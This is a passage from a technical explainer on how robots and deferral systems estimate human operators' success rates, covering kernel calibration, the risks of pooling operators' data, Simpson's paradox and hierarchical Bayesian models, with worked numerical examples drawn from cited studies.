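| A fixed number of human demonstrations, then the learned controller | 934 | 349 | 517 |
| Choose by each controller's average cost, ignoring the state | 1,178 | 473 | – |
| Ready-made controller only | 1,613 | 443 | – |
| Learned controller only, without demonstrations | 4,947 | 1,811 | – |

Predicting success helped most clearly in block pushing. The ready-made controller could do only about 70% of those tasks, but the agent tended to choose it for the ones that it could do. Choosing among the same three options by average cost did much worse, but that method also chose at random more often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the predictions.

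In simulated driving, the simple rule of giving 130 demonstrations and then switching to the learned controller had a slightly lower cost, but the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. Rigter and colleagues think this task was easy enough to learn from demonstrations alone. A designer would also not know in advance that 130 was a good number, and with 70 demonstrations the same rule had a cost of 517.

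On the real robot, both methods used 142 demonstrations. Given their costs, the agent that predicted success must have failed 60 times, and the agent that didn't predict success 75 times. The difference is encouraging, but each method was run only once. A person who did all 400 attempts without failing would have cost only 400, so neither method had yet saved anything over full human control.

All these results depend on fixing the human's success rate at 1. The method could instead have estimated that rate from the operator's own outcomes. With a cost of 1 for asking the human and 5 for a failure, the agent computes an expected cost of 1 for any human attempt. The true expected cost is 1.5 with operator A and 3.5 with operator B, compared with 2 for a controller that succeeds 60% of the time.

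Estimating the operator's success rate would have taken more data than the experiment produced. If an operator succeeds about 80% of the time, 142 trials give a margin of error of about 0.07 for the overall rate. If those trials are spread evenly over eight door positions, each position gets about 18 trials, and the margin of error for its rate is nearly 0.2.

### Choosing the kernel's width and checking calibration

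The kernel's length scale determines how much the agent generalises across tasks. Suppose an operator has succeeded in 38 of 40 easy tasks and 22 of 40 hard ones. If the length scale is too large, all 80 trials count equally and the estimate is 0.74 for both kinds of task. The standard deviation is only 0.05, so the agent is confident in an estimate that is too low for easy tasks and too high for hard ones. It will hand hard tasks to the operator even though the controller, with a success rate of 0.6, is slightly better at them.

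If the kernel is too narrow, past trials barely affect the estimate for a new state. The estimate stays close to the prior, which here has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, however many trials the operator has done.

A calibration check can reveal both faults. Predictions are calibrated if tasks with a predicted success rate of 70% succeed about 70% of the time. The agent sets some trials aside, predicts their outcomes from the rest and compares the predictions with what happened. Suppose it holds out 20 easy tasks, of which 19 succeeded, and 20 hard ones, of which 11 succeeded:

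| Kernel | Prediction for easy tasks | Prediction for hard tasks | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too wide | 0.74 | 0.74 | −22.5 |
| Too narrow | 0.50 | 0.50 | −27.7 |
| Separates easy from hard | 0.93 | 0.55 | −17.8 |
| Actual success rate | 0.95 | 0.55 | |

The narrow kernel fails the check because it predicts that 50% of the tasks will succeed, when 75% do. The wide kernel passes if the agent checks only the overall rate, since it predicts 74%, but checking easy and hard tasks separately reveals its error. The log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes, also reveals the error and doesn't require defining groups. Values closer to zero are better.

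The length scale has to be chosen on trials that weren't used to fit the estimate. When Goetschalckx and colleagues tested their method on recognising handwritten digits, it misclassified 11% of the test digits with the length scale that had the highest likelihood on the training data, and 3% with the best length scale. Rigter and colleagues had a partly trained policy attempt 50 tasks, then picked the length scale that best predicted the outcomes of another 50. They used that length scale for both autonomous controllers. A human operator may need a different length scale, or a different measure of distance. For example, glare on the camera image could ruin a person's attempt while leaving the depth readings, and therefore the kernel, unchanged.

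### Newer estimators

Some recent systems estimate the operator's abilities and derive a success rate from them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) studies a nursing robot that can ask either a person in the room or a remote operator to fix a problem. Each problem has three scores from 0 to 1, one each for the physical ability, cognitive ability and speed it requires. For each ability, the robot keeps a lower and an upper bound on what the operator can manage, starting at 0 and 1. The operator's chance of meeting a requirement is 1 below the lower bound and 0 above the upper bound, and falls linearly between them. For example, an operator with bounds of 0.4 and 0.8 has a 0.75 chance of meeting a requirement of 0.5. The robot multiplies the three chances to predict the success rate. After each trial, it adjusts the bounds to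 bring its predictions closer to the operator's record on similar problems.

*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach and tested it in simulation. The approach can predict success on a task nobody has tried, provided someone can score the task's requirements. But it summarizes the operator's record as the ratio of successes to trials, which is the same for 1 success in 1 trial as for 100 in 100.

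Genua and colleagues tested their version on 20 people working in pairs. It raised the share of problems solved within the time limit to 85%, from 69% when problems were assigned at random. The remote operators' success rate rose from 40.5% to 55%, probably because the robot sent them more suitable problems. The people in the room solved nearly everything under either method, so even a simple count of successes would have identified them as the better choice. The study therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the predicted success rates were. Genua and colleagues note that their model leaves out fatigue and assumes a fixed list of possible problems.

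Other work estimates something close to a success rate. In *BEE*, Zhao and colleagues modelled how consistent human corrections are and used this to decide how closely the robot should follow them. The method reached an average success rate of 91%, against 58% for a method that used corrections without accounting for their consistency. However, consistent corrections can still be wrong, because an operator may make the same mistake every time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an alert policy on past missions to recognise when human help is likely to be useful.

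A neural network could also replace the kernel. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to output a beta distribution for each step in an AI system's reasoning. The training data record how many of the continuations tried from each step reach a correct answer. The same training could in principle work on operators' outcomes, but an operator usually gets only one attempt at each situation and learns from it, while a computer can restart from the same step as often as needed.

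## What goes wrong when operators' data are pooled

To estimate one operator's success rate, an agent must know which trials were that operator's. Many logs lack this information, because several people share a workstation or because the designer merged everyone's trials to get enough data. Complete pooling means estimating one success rate from all operators' trials, as if they came from one person. This causes problems when operators' true success rates differ, which is called skill heterogeneity.

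In *Smooth Operator* (2026), 18 people wore sensor gloves to control a robot hand that had to pick up a card, rotate a cube or pivot a screwdriver. Most were complete novices and a few were experts. The participants differed so much that the researchers warn that differences between users can easily hide differences between the control algorithms being tested.

Operators also differ in when they act. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to redirect it when it ran into difficulty. Everyone saw the same recording up to the moment they stepped in. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the more experienced people, who gave the robot more time to free itself. An agent trained on the pooled interventions could treat a novice's caution as a sign that the robot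 was in trouble. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the test seems to treat the interventions as 108 independent observations, although they came from 27 people who each supervised four runs.

### A precise estimate that fits nobody

Suppose that operators A and B, who succeed 90% and 50% of the time, each contribute half of a log of 200 trials, and that the log does not record who did what. About 140 trials succeed, so the pooled success rate is 0.7. Its 95% interval is

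0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200),

or about 0.64 to 0.76, which contains neither person's rate. With 2,000 trials the interval shrinks to between 0.68 and 0.72, and with 20,000 to between 0.694 and 0.706. More data makes the agent surer of a number that is true of nobody.

The interval is a fair description of the pair's average, and you can rely on it to predict how many of the next 1,000 handovers will succeed, as long as A and B keep sharing the work equally. But it is a mistake to apply it to whichever operator is on duty now. A calibration check on the overall rate would miss this mistake, as with the kernel that was too wide, and checking each operator separately requires knowing who did each trial.

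Even for the pair as a whole, the pooled rate underestimates the chance of a run of failures. If every task succeeded independently with probability 0.7, five tasks in a row would all fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 412. When one person does all five, the true probability is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.5⁵, or about 1 in 64, and nearly all of these runs happen while B is on duty.

An average can also hide how much a robot's performance depends on who trained it. In a study of learning from imperfect corrections, Zhao and colleagues had one skilled and one unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. With a method that imitates the operator's corrections, the two training runs averaged 63% success after an hour, but the lower confidence bound fell as low as 40%. Their own method, which also learns from reward, held steady at about 74%. The comparison is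 only suggestive because there was just one run per operator.

### Ignoring the evidence of a failure

An agent that keeps a belief about who is on duty switches to the autonomous controller after one failure, because its forecast for the operator drops from 0.70 to 0.57.

An agent that pools the data counts the same failure as its 201st trial. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, its estimate moves from 0.698 to 0.695, and the human stays in control. It would take 33 failures in a row to bring the estimate down to 0.6. If B stayed on duty and succeeded half the time, the drop to 0.6 would take about 200 trials and lose about 20 successes. If A and B kept alternating, the estimate would stay near 0.7 and the agent would go on handing work to B indefinitely.

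The advantage of keeping a belief depends on how long each person stays. Suppose that a shift lasts ten tasks, that A and B work equally many shifts, and that the agent hands over each task until its forecast for the operator drops below 0.6. The expected successes per shift are:

| Agent | A on duty | B on duty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the pooled rate | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Updates a belief about who is on duty | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
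| Knows who is on duty | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Updating a belief about who the operator is gains only about a third of what the agent could gain by knowing the operator's identity. The agent has to see B fail before it can infer that B is on shift. It also loses a little with A, because one in ten of A's shifts starts with a failure, after which the agent uses the controller for the rest of the shift and never collects the evidence that the operator is A. Where operators can log in by name, logging in is better than having the agent infer who they are.

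### The Angry Birds experiment

Costen and colleagues tested pooling directly in their Angry Birds experiment. One agent kept a belief about whether the simulated human was the strong or the weak program, while a pooled agent used a single model that blended the two. The single game level had five birds and six pigs, so clearing it required hitting at least two pigs with one bird. The agent's reward was the number of pigs hit, plus a bonus of 10 for hitting all of them.

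The weak program aimed at a random pig and ignored anything in the way. The strong program had won the Angry Birds AI competition in 2013 and 2014. The autonomous player was a third program. It chose at random among the shots with a clear path to a pig, or aimed at a random pig if no path was clear.

The researchers built the models by counting how often each combination of remaining birds and pigs led to each possible next combination in their recorded games. If the strong program played in 25% of games, for example, the belief-based agent initially gave it a probability of 0.25, and the pooled agent's model drew 25% of its data from it. Both agents therefore had the same information about how common strong players were, but only the belief-based agent could use a player's shots to work out which kind it was facing.

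This is why the belief-based agent hit more pigs when the games had a mix of players. Costen and colleagues give the example of a human who misses an easy shot. After the miss, the agent considers it more likely that it is playing with the weak program, which can change who takes the next shot.

In a second test, both agents assumed that half the players were strong, while the true share ranged from 0 to 100%. This time the belief-based agent did better at every mix, including the extremes. When every player is weak, the other agent's half-strong model is wrong in every game and stays wrong however many shots are missed, whereas the belief-based agent starts with the same wrong assumption but can correct it during the game. Average scores in both tests ranged from roughly 3.6 to 5.2 pigs, so the possible gains were modest.

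The experiment had no human participants, which limits what it shows about human operators. The agent knew that each player was one of exactly two types. Real people have intermediate levels of skill, and they may be good at some shots and bad at others. They also learn and get tired. The framework can represent these changes, but this test left them out. The experiment does show that pooling can lower performance even when the pooled model contains the right proportion of each type of player.

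*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to several robots that share one operator of unknown skill. The robots bid for the operator's help using a shared belief about that skill, which the system updates after each attempt. In both settings tested, this beat a method that calculated the benefit of help before deployment from success rates assumed to be known. A system that relies on a pooled rate computed in advance has the same weakness, because it can't adapt when the actual operator performs differently.

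### Reversals caused by the mix of tasks

Keeping a separate total for each operator avoids complete pooling, but the totals can still mislead if they mix different kinds of task. Leave aside the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and suppose that A and B have these records:

| Operator | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

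A succeeds more often than B on both easy and hard tasks, but B has the higher overall success rate because most of A's tasks were hard and most of B's were easy. This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. Each overall rate is the average of the operator's easy and hard rates, weighted by the share of tasks of each kind. A's is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, while B's is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If both operators did equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A would succeed 82.5% of the time and B 75%.

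An agent that relied on the totals might give the hard tasks to B. If A and B swapped workloads and kept their rates on easy and hard tasks, A's total would rise to 90% and B's would fall to 66%. Together they would complete 156 of the 200 tasks instead of 159, because A's advantage is larger on hard tasks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a reversal cannot happen if both operators have the same mix of tasks, or if one operator's worst rate is higher than the other's best. In the example, A's 70% on hard tasks is well below B's 90% on easy ones, so the mix can decide which total is higher.

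The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals appeared in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure offers little reassurance here, because work is seldom assigned at random. A sensible supervisor gives the hardest jobs to the best people, and this is how reversals arise. *Causal Confirmation Measures* analyses a similar case involving two treatments for kidney stones. One treatment worked better for both small and large stones, but its overall success rate was lower, 78% against 83%, because doctors used it more often for large stones, which are harder to treat. Weighting both treatments' success rates by the same mix of stone sizes gives the better treatment the higher overall rate.

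More data does not solve the problem. With only 100 tasks each, chance could explain the differences between A and B. If they did 1,000 tasks each with the same proportions, both A's lead on each kind of task and B's lead in the totals would be statistically significant.

The remedy is for the agent to compare operators on similar tasks, judging similarity only by conditions before the operator took over. If a part jams during the operator's attempt, counting the task as hard would excuse a careless operator and hide the skill of one who avoids jams.

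### Testing for differences between operators

Some variation between operators is just luck, so the agent needs a way to tell whether the differences in its records are larger than chance would produce. Pearson's chi-square test, which the lost office robot used to decide when to replan, can do this too. If operator i has sᵢ successes in nᵢ trials and the pooled success rate is p, then

χ² = the sum over all operators of (sᵢ − nᵢp)² / (nᵢp(1 − p)).

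Suppose five operators each do 20 trials of the same kind of task and succeed 19, 17, 15, 10 and 9 times. The pooled success rate is 70/100 = 0.7, so each operator's expected number of successes is 14. The differences from 14 are 5, 3, 1, −4 and −5, and their squares add up to 76. Dividing 76 by 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 gives a χ² of about 18.1.

The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of operators minus one because the agent estimated p from the same data. For 4 degrees of freedom, the University of Arizona's *χ2 distribution critical values* lists a threshold of 9.49 at the 5% level and 18.47 at the 0.1% level. If all five operators had the same true success rate, results this uneven would occur about once in 850 times, so the agent should stop treating them as one person.

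The test does not show which operators differ or by how much. The standard deviation of the five observed rates gives a simple indication of the size of the differences. It is 0.22, whereas chance alone would give about 0.10.

With few trials, the test can easily miss a large difference. If A succeeds in 9 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10, matching their true rates, χ² is 3.81, just below the threshold of 3.84 for two operators. The test is also only approximate with so few expected failures. With 20 trials each and the same proportions, χ² is 7.62 and the test detects the difference. With a large enough log, the test also detects differences that would rarely affect a decision. For two operators who succeed 70% and 72% of the time in 10,000 trials each, χ² is 9.7.

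The test also assumes that trials are independent and comparable, so network trouble during one operator's shift could produce a high χ² even if the operators were equally skilled.

### When one rate for everyone is good enough

Pooling does no harm when the best decision is the same for every operator. If a controller succeeds 60% of the time and two operators succeed 75% and 85% of the time, an agent that uses a pooled rate of 80% for both will correctly hand over to either one. Pooling causes wrong decisions when some operators are better than the controller and others are worse.

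Pooling can also give better estimates than separate records when each record is short. If a pooled rate m comes from plenty of data, its squared error for an operator with true rate p is (p − m)². The expected squared error of the operator's own observed rate after n trials is p(1 − p)/n. The operator's own record becomes the better guide once

n > p(1 − p) / (p − m)².

In the running example, with m = 0.7, this takes only 3 trials for A and 7 for B. If their true rates were 0.75 and 0.65, it would take more than 75 trials for A and 91 for B.

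A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, shows this with baseball players. It uses 45 attempts at hitting the ball by each of 18 players in the 1970 season to predict their results for the rest of the season. The pooled success rate was 0.27, with an 80% interval of 0.25 to 0.29. Complete pooling had a log-likelihood of −74.7, compared with −97.2 for separate estimates for each player. Two models that shared data between players without treating them as identical scored −74.3 and −71.6, so complete pooling was almost as good as the better of them and much better than separate estimates.

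The players differed in ability, but their first 45 attempts were too few to show it. For those attempts, χ² is 19.0, below the 5% threshold of 27.6 for 18 players. For the rest of the season, when most players had several hundred attempts, it is about 38.

Complete pooling was still badly wrong about some individuals. It predicted 98 more hits for Roberto Clemente, with an 80% range of 85 to 111, but he made 127. It predicted 157 for Billy Williams, who made 195. Clemente had started the season with the best record of the 18 players, but Williams had started below average, so an estimate based only on his own record would have been even further off.

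A pooled rate is the right quantity for decisions about the whole group. *Smooth Operator* compared four algorithms that translate a person's hand movements into commands for a robot hand. A company that must choose one algorithm for all its operators needs to know how well each works on average. The study therefore estimated each algorithm's average success rate across the group, and these rates ranged from 26.6% to 54.1%. Participants tried the algorithms in a balanced order so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one algorithm.

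Trials by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the agent should not treat them all as independent, even when estimating a group average. Suppose a designer wants the average success rate of a large workforce in which half the people are like A and half are like B, and ten randomly chosen operators do 20 trials each. The usual formula for 200 independent trials gives a margin of error of 0.06, but the true margin is about 0.14, because a sample of ten may easily include too many people like A or too many like B. Unlimited trials from the same ten people would reduce the margin only to 0.12, so the designer needs to recruit more operators.

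## Sharing data between operators without treating them as one

An agent can estimate each operator's success rate separately while letting the other operators' data pull uncertain estimates toward the group. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and two of the baseball models used it. It falls between using one success rate for everybody and estimating each person's rate only from their own record.

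### The hierarchical beta-binomial model

The usual model for successes and failures has two levels. At the upper level, the true success rates of a workforce's operators follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). At the lower level, each operator's successes and failures depend only on that operator's own rate. The agent uses the upper-level distribution as its prior for every operator's rate, then updates its estimate for each operator with that operator's own trials.

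Suppose the records of earlier operators suggest a group prior of Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.70 and the weight of 10 trials. A newcomer has succeeded in 1 of 4 trials, and a veteran in 60 of 100:

| Operator | Own record | Group average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.25 | 0.70 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Veteran | 0.60 | 0.70 | 67/110 = 0.61 |

The estimate is a weighted average of the operator's own rate and the group's:

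estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + a + b).

The newcomer's four trials have a weight of 4/14, or 0.29, so the estimate stays close to the group average. The veteran's hundred trials have a weight of 0.91, so the group average has little effect on the veteran's estimate. Pulling estimates toward the group average in this way is called shrinkage. The newcomer's estimate is still very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with the veteran's 0.05, and one more success would raise the newcomer's estimate to 0.60, level with the autonomous controller.

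If true success rates really do follow Beta(7, 3), the typical (root-mean-square) error of each method is:

| Method | After 4 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own record | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| Group average | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Partial pooling | 0.12 | 0.042 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in both columns, but its advantage over the operator's own record nearly disappears once the record is long.

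### Learning how strongly to share

The sum a + b, written k below, is the strength of the prior. The agent can learn it from how much operators differ. If operators have n trials each and the group average is m, the expected variance of their observed success rates is

m(1 − m)/n × [1 + (n − 1)/(k + 1)].

The part before the brackets is the variance from chance alone. The term in brackets is the factor by which real differences between operators increase that variance. If k is very large, all operators have nearly the same true rate and the factor is close to 1.

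The five operators discussed earlier succeeded 19, 17, 15, 10 and 9 times in 20 trials each. Their observed rates have a variance of 0.0475, while chance alone would give 0.21/20 = 0.0105. The term in brackets is therefore about 4.5, which makes k about 4.4. The group prior is roughly Beta(3.1, 1.3) and has less than a quarter of the weight of each operator's own 20 trials. The operator with 10 successes gets an estimate of 0.54.

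Suppose the agent had worked with only the first three operators before meeting the one who succeeds 10 times in 20. The three have similar records, so the same formula gives a k of 32 and a group average of 0.85. The fourth operator's estimate is then 0.72, and the agent hands over work that the controller would do better. The operator's own record is the same in both cases, but here the agent had worked with too few people to learn how much people vary.

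Longer records for the same few operators don't solve this problem. Even if five operators' true rates were known exactly, the usual 95% interval for the spread in the whole workforce would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the spread among those five. With 50 operators, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 times. A cautious agent therefore also keeps a probability distribution over k and averages its estimates over the plausible values. This matters most when the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, because the formula then gives an infinite k and the agent returns to complete pooling.

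### How helpful each person is

*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) applied partial pooling to people who help a lost robot. Each of the 140 online participants played an IT administrator with 28 jobs to do in a virtual office with 31 rooms. During 20 of the jobs, a mail robot appeared and either went past or asked the participant to lead it to a room.

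The researchers varied how busy participants were and how often the robot asked for help. They measured busyness as the minimum time needed to reach the next job divided by the time available. It was 0 during breaks, 1/7 when participants had just enough time to help and still do the job, and 1/3 when they had barely enough time for the job alone. The robot asked for help in 20% to 100% of encounters, depending on the participant's group.

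The robot made 1,260 requests. Participants led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, ignored it 45.3% of the time, and clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time. In the remaining 4.1% of requests, they led it wrongly or agreed by mistake.

The model is a logistic mixed model. "Mixed" means that some of its numbers are the same for everybody, while one differs from person to person. The probability that a person helps is

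P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ,

where b is busyness and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. The personal term h, which the researchers call latent helpfulness, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5.89. The fit learns that variance from all participants together, just as the beta-binomial model learns k.

The fitted numbers imply the following probabilities when the robot asks in 40% of encounters:

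| Person | On a break | Medium busyness | High busyness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more helpful than average | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| One standard deviation less helpful | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Differences between people matter as much here as differences in circumstances. A helpful person who is very busy is still more likely to help than an unhelpful person on a break. Asking often made busy people less willing to help but had no clear effect on people on a break.

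The model measures willingness as well as ability. Participants agreed to about a third of the requests, and roughly 88% of those ended at the right room, so nearly all the failures were refusals or silences. Some participants thought a robot ought to know the building already, while others felt sorry for it. A high h therefore identifies someone likely to say yes. Identifying who steers well would require estimating availability and accuracy separately.

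Nanavati and colleagues then built the model into a planner. Whenever the robot meets someone, it either asks for help or picks a room at random, with a 1 in 31 chance of being right. Reaching the right room adds 1 point and each request subtracts 0.2. The robot starts with the group's distribution as its estimate of a new person's helpfulness and updates that estimate after each request.

Including busyness changes what the robot learns from a refusal. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a new person is equally likely to be any of the three in the table. The robot's forecast for a request during a break is 0.49. If the person refuses during a break, the forecast falls to 0.26. If they refuse when very busy, it falls only to 0.44, because almost anyone would have refused. (The actual planner updates more slowly than this. The model mispredicted 22% of responses, so the researchers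 added an allowance for unexplained behaviour.)

In a second study, 100 people each met two robots. One used the full model. For half the participants the other robot's model left out individual differences, and for the rest it left out busyness and frequency of asking. The averages per person were:

| Model | Score | Requests | Requests that got no help | Right rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.74 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
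| Without individual differences | 1.87 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Without circumstances | 1.80 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

The full model scored about 1.5 times as much as either alternative. Roughly half of the gain came from making fewer requests and the rest from reaching more rooms, although the difference in rooms reached was not statistically significant on its own. The robot whose model ignored individual differences kept asking people who had repeatedly turned it down.

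The study uses real people's decisions, which is unusual in this field. But participants gave up only time and points in a game when they helped, there was never more than one person in the office, and the fitted numbers may not carry over to a real building. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that a robot that learns who is helpful could burden the same people repeatedly. They suggest penalising repeated requests to one person.

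### One skill behind several tasks

The agent can share data between one person's tasks as well as between people. If it keeps a separate beta distribution for each kind of task, it learns nothing about an operator's chances of threading a belt when they fail to steer through a gap. If it instead models a latent skill, an unobserved number that affects success at both tasks, evidence about one task changes its forecast for the other.

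In *Planning with Hidden Parameter Polynomial MDPs*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2023) show how to do this exactly. In their model, each probability in an MDP is a polynomial in hidden parameters between 0 and 1, meaning a sum of powers and products of those parameters. The prior is also a polynomial. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of what happened, and the product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so the agent can compute its new belief without approximation.

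Suppose an operator has a skill t, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The success rates on two tasks are

task 1: 0.4 + 0.3t

task 2: 0.1 + 0.9t.

The mean of t is 0.50, so the agent expects the operator to succeed at task 2 with probability 0.55. The operator now fails at task 1. The probability of that failure is 0.6 − 0.3t, which averages 0.45 over all values of t. The new density is

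(0.6 − 0.3t) / 0.45 = 4/3 − 2t/3,

which slopes down from 1.33 at t = 0 to 0.67 at t = 1. Its mean is 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9, or 0.44. The forecast for task 2 drops to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.50, although the operator has not attempted it.

A failure at task 2 would have lowered the mean of t to 0.33, because success at task 2 depends much more on skill than success at task 1 does. If the operator fails at task 1 and then succeeds at task 2, the density is proportional to (0.6 − 0.3t)(0.1 + 0.9t) and the mean rises to 0.59.

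Each trial can raise the degree of the polynomial by one, so the formula gets longer as trials accumulate. Costen and colleagues limit this growth by periodically fitting a simpler polynomial to the belief. The common alternative is to keep a list of candidate parameter values and adjust the weight on each. This works well enough for one skill, but the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

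The 2023 experiments were two simulations with no human operators. In the harder one, an underwater glider crossed a stretch of sea without knowing how strongly the currents would push it. It reached its goal in all 100 runs with the exact belief, but with weighted candidates it failed to arrive within 75 steps in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the version and the number of candidates. This is good evidence for the method of calculation, but the experiments did not test whether human skill follows such a formula. A designer would also have to estimate numbers like 0.4 and 0.3 from many operators who had done both tasks.

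### Operators the agent has never met

A related field, learning to defer, trains a classifier together with a rule for passing difficult cases to a human expert. The classifier corresponds to the autonomous controller. Early systems learned the habits of particular experts, so a hospital would need to retrain its system whenever a different radiologist came on duty.

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) treats each expert as a draw from a population. A new expert first decides a small set of cases with known answers, such as a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift. A neural network summarizes the expert from these decisions, and the deferral rule uses that summary together with the new case. One version gives more weight to past decisions on similar cases, as the kernel did for the gaps of different widths.

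They compared this with a system that models only the average expert. In one simulation, three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the classifier could only guess between two answers on one group of hard cases. The average-expert system made the same choices whoever was available, so it passed too many cases to the worst expert and too few to the best. The adaptive system kept every case when the worst expert was available and passed on all the hard cases when the best one was. In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, the adaptive systems' advantage shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike.

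When a new expert had no recorded past decisions, one version of the system handled nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but it would give the expert almost no chance to build a record, so the warm-up cases are essential.

Training such a system takes a lot of labelled data from many experts. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, address the standard requirement that every expert label the entire training set, and allow for missing labels. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, went further and used a few labelled examples per expert to predict where that expert would be right on all the others. They then trained Tailor and colleagues' system on these predictions. Half of the ten simulated experts in their tests were new to the system. The table shows the change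 in accuracy on a set of photographs, in percentage points, compared with never deferring:

| Classes each expert knew (of 10) | Adapts to the expert | Models the average expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 | −11.8 |
| 5 | +4.9 | −3.8 |
| 8 | +12.7 | +9.3 |

When the experts were weak, adapting to each one reduced the harm from deferring to them, but the adaptive system still did worse than a classifier working alone. The method also needs each expert to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given kind of case. The simulated experts behaved this way, but a tired or distracted person often doesn't.

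Some newer systems avoid retraining. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), a classifier produces a set of plausible answers, and ambiguous cases go to the expert who seems best suited to them from a short assessment of each. This method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than trained systems. Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, describe a system that lets experts come and go while it runs and learns only from the outcomes of its own choices. They prove that its total shortfall over T decisions grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on the average shortfall per decision halves each time T grows eightfold. In a simulation with three experts, the system rarely chose the expert who answered at random.

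The problem is harder when an expert is unlike anyone in the training data. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) proposed a Bayesian model of expert behaviour for such cases. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier methods falter because their networks receive an expert's skills as a list in a fixed order, one entry per class, and can learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. If nobody in training was good at class 7, the network was never trained on what to do with someone who is. The 2026 system gives the deferral rule only a few numbers, including the classifier's confidence in its preferred answer and the expert's estimated skill at that same class. This is close to the comparison of operator and controller that this subject began with. The system improved results for unfamiliar experts in tests that included medical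 images and real human annotators.

### When sharing misleads

Partial pooling lowers the average error across a workforce, but it can raise the error for unusual operators. Suppose earlier operators all had success rates near 0.5, and the agent has learned the strong prior Beta(20, 20). Operator A, who succeeds 90% of the time, joins and succeeds in 9 of 10 trial tasks. The agent's estimate for A is 29/50 = 0.58, just below the controller's 0.6, so it stops handing work to A.

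The agent can at least detect that A's results are unusual, since under that prior a new operator would do this well only about 2% of the time. That is a reason to offer A more trial tasks before deciding, or to use a prior that makes exceptional operators more probable. Learning to defer has a similar problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* finds that existing methods for choosing among several experts can suppress rare specialists, and proposes estimating each expert's usefulness separately.

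The shape of the prior can also be wrong. Suppose half of the operators succeed 90% of the time and the other half 50%. Their success rates have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a single peak at about 0.88 and makes a rate of 0.65 quite plausible, although no operator has that rate. For an operator with 6 successes in 10 trials, this prior gives an estimate of 0.63, and the agent hands over. A prior that included the two groups would give a 95% probability that this operator belongs to the weaker one, and an estimate of 0.52.

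A mixture of two beta distributions can represent two groups of operators that differ in reliability, though an agent needs a fair number of operators to distinguish two groups from a single group that varies widely. This is easier if the designer already knows what separates the groups, such as training, certification or years of experience. Any of these can provide a better initial estimate for a new operator than the average of all operators.

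A single latent skill can give misleading forecasts when the tasks have little to do with each other. In the example with t, five failures in a row at task 1 lower the forecast for task 2 from 0.55 to 0.34. If task 1 is steering a robot and task 2 is reading a map, the operator may be good at the second, but the lower forecast makes the agent less likely to find out. The formula for task 1 also cannot describe anyone who succeeds less than 40% or more than 70% of the time, however many trials the agent collects. Genua and colleagues' nursing robot avoids part of the problem by tracking three abilities separately, but it needs more data on each person.

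### Testing on operators left out of the fitting

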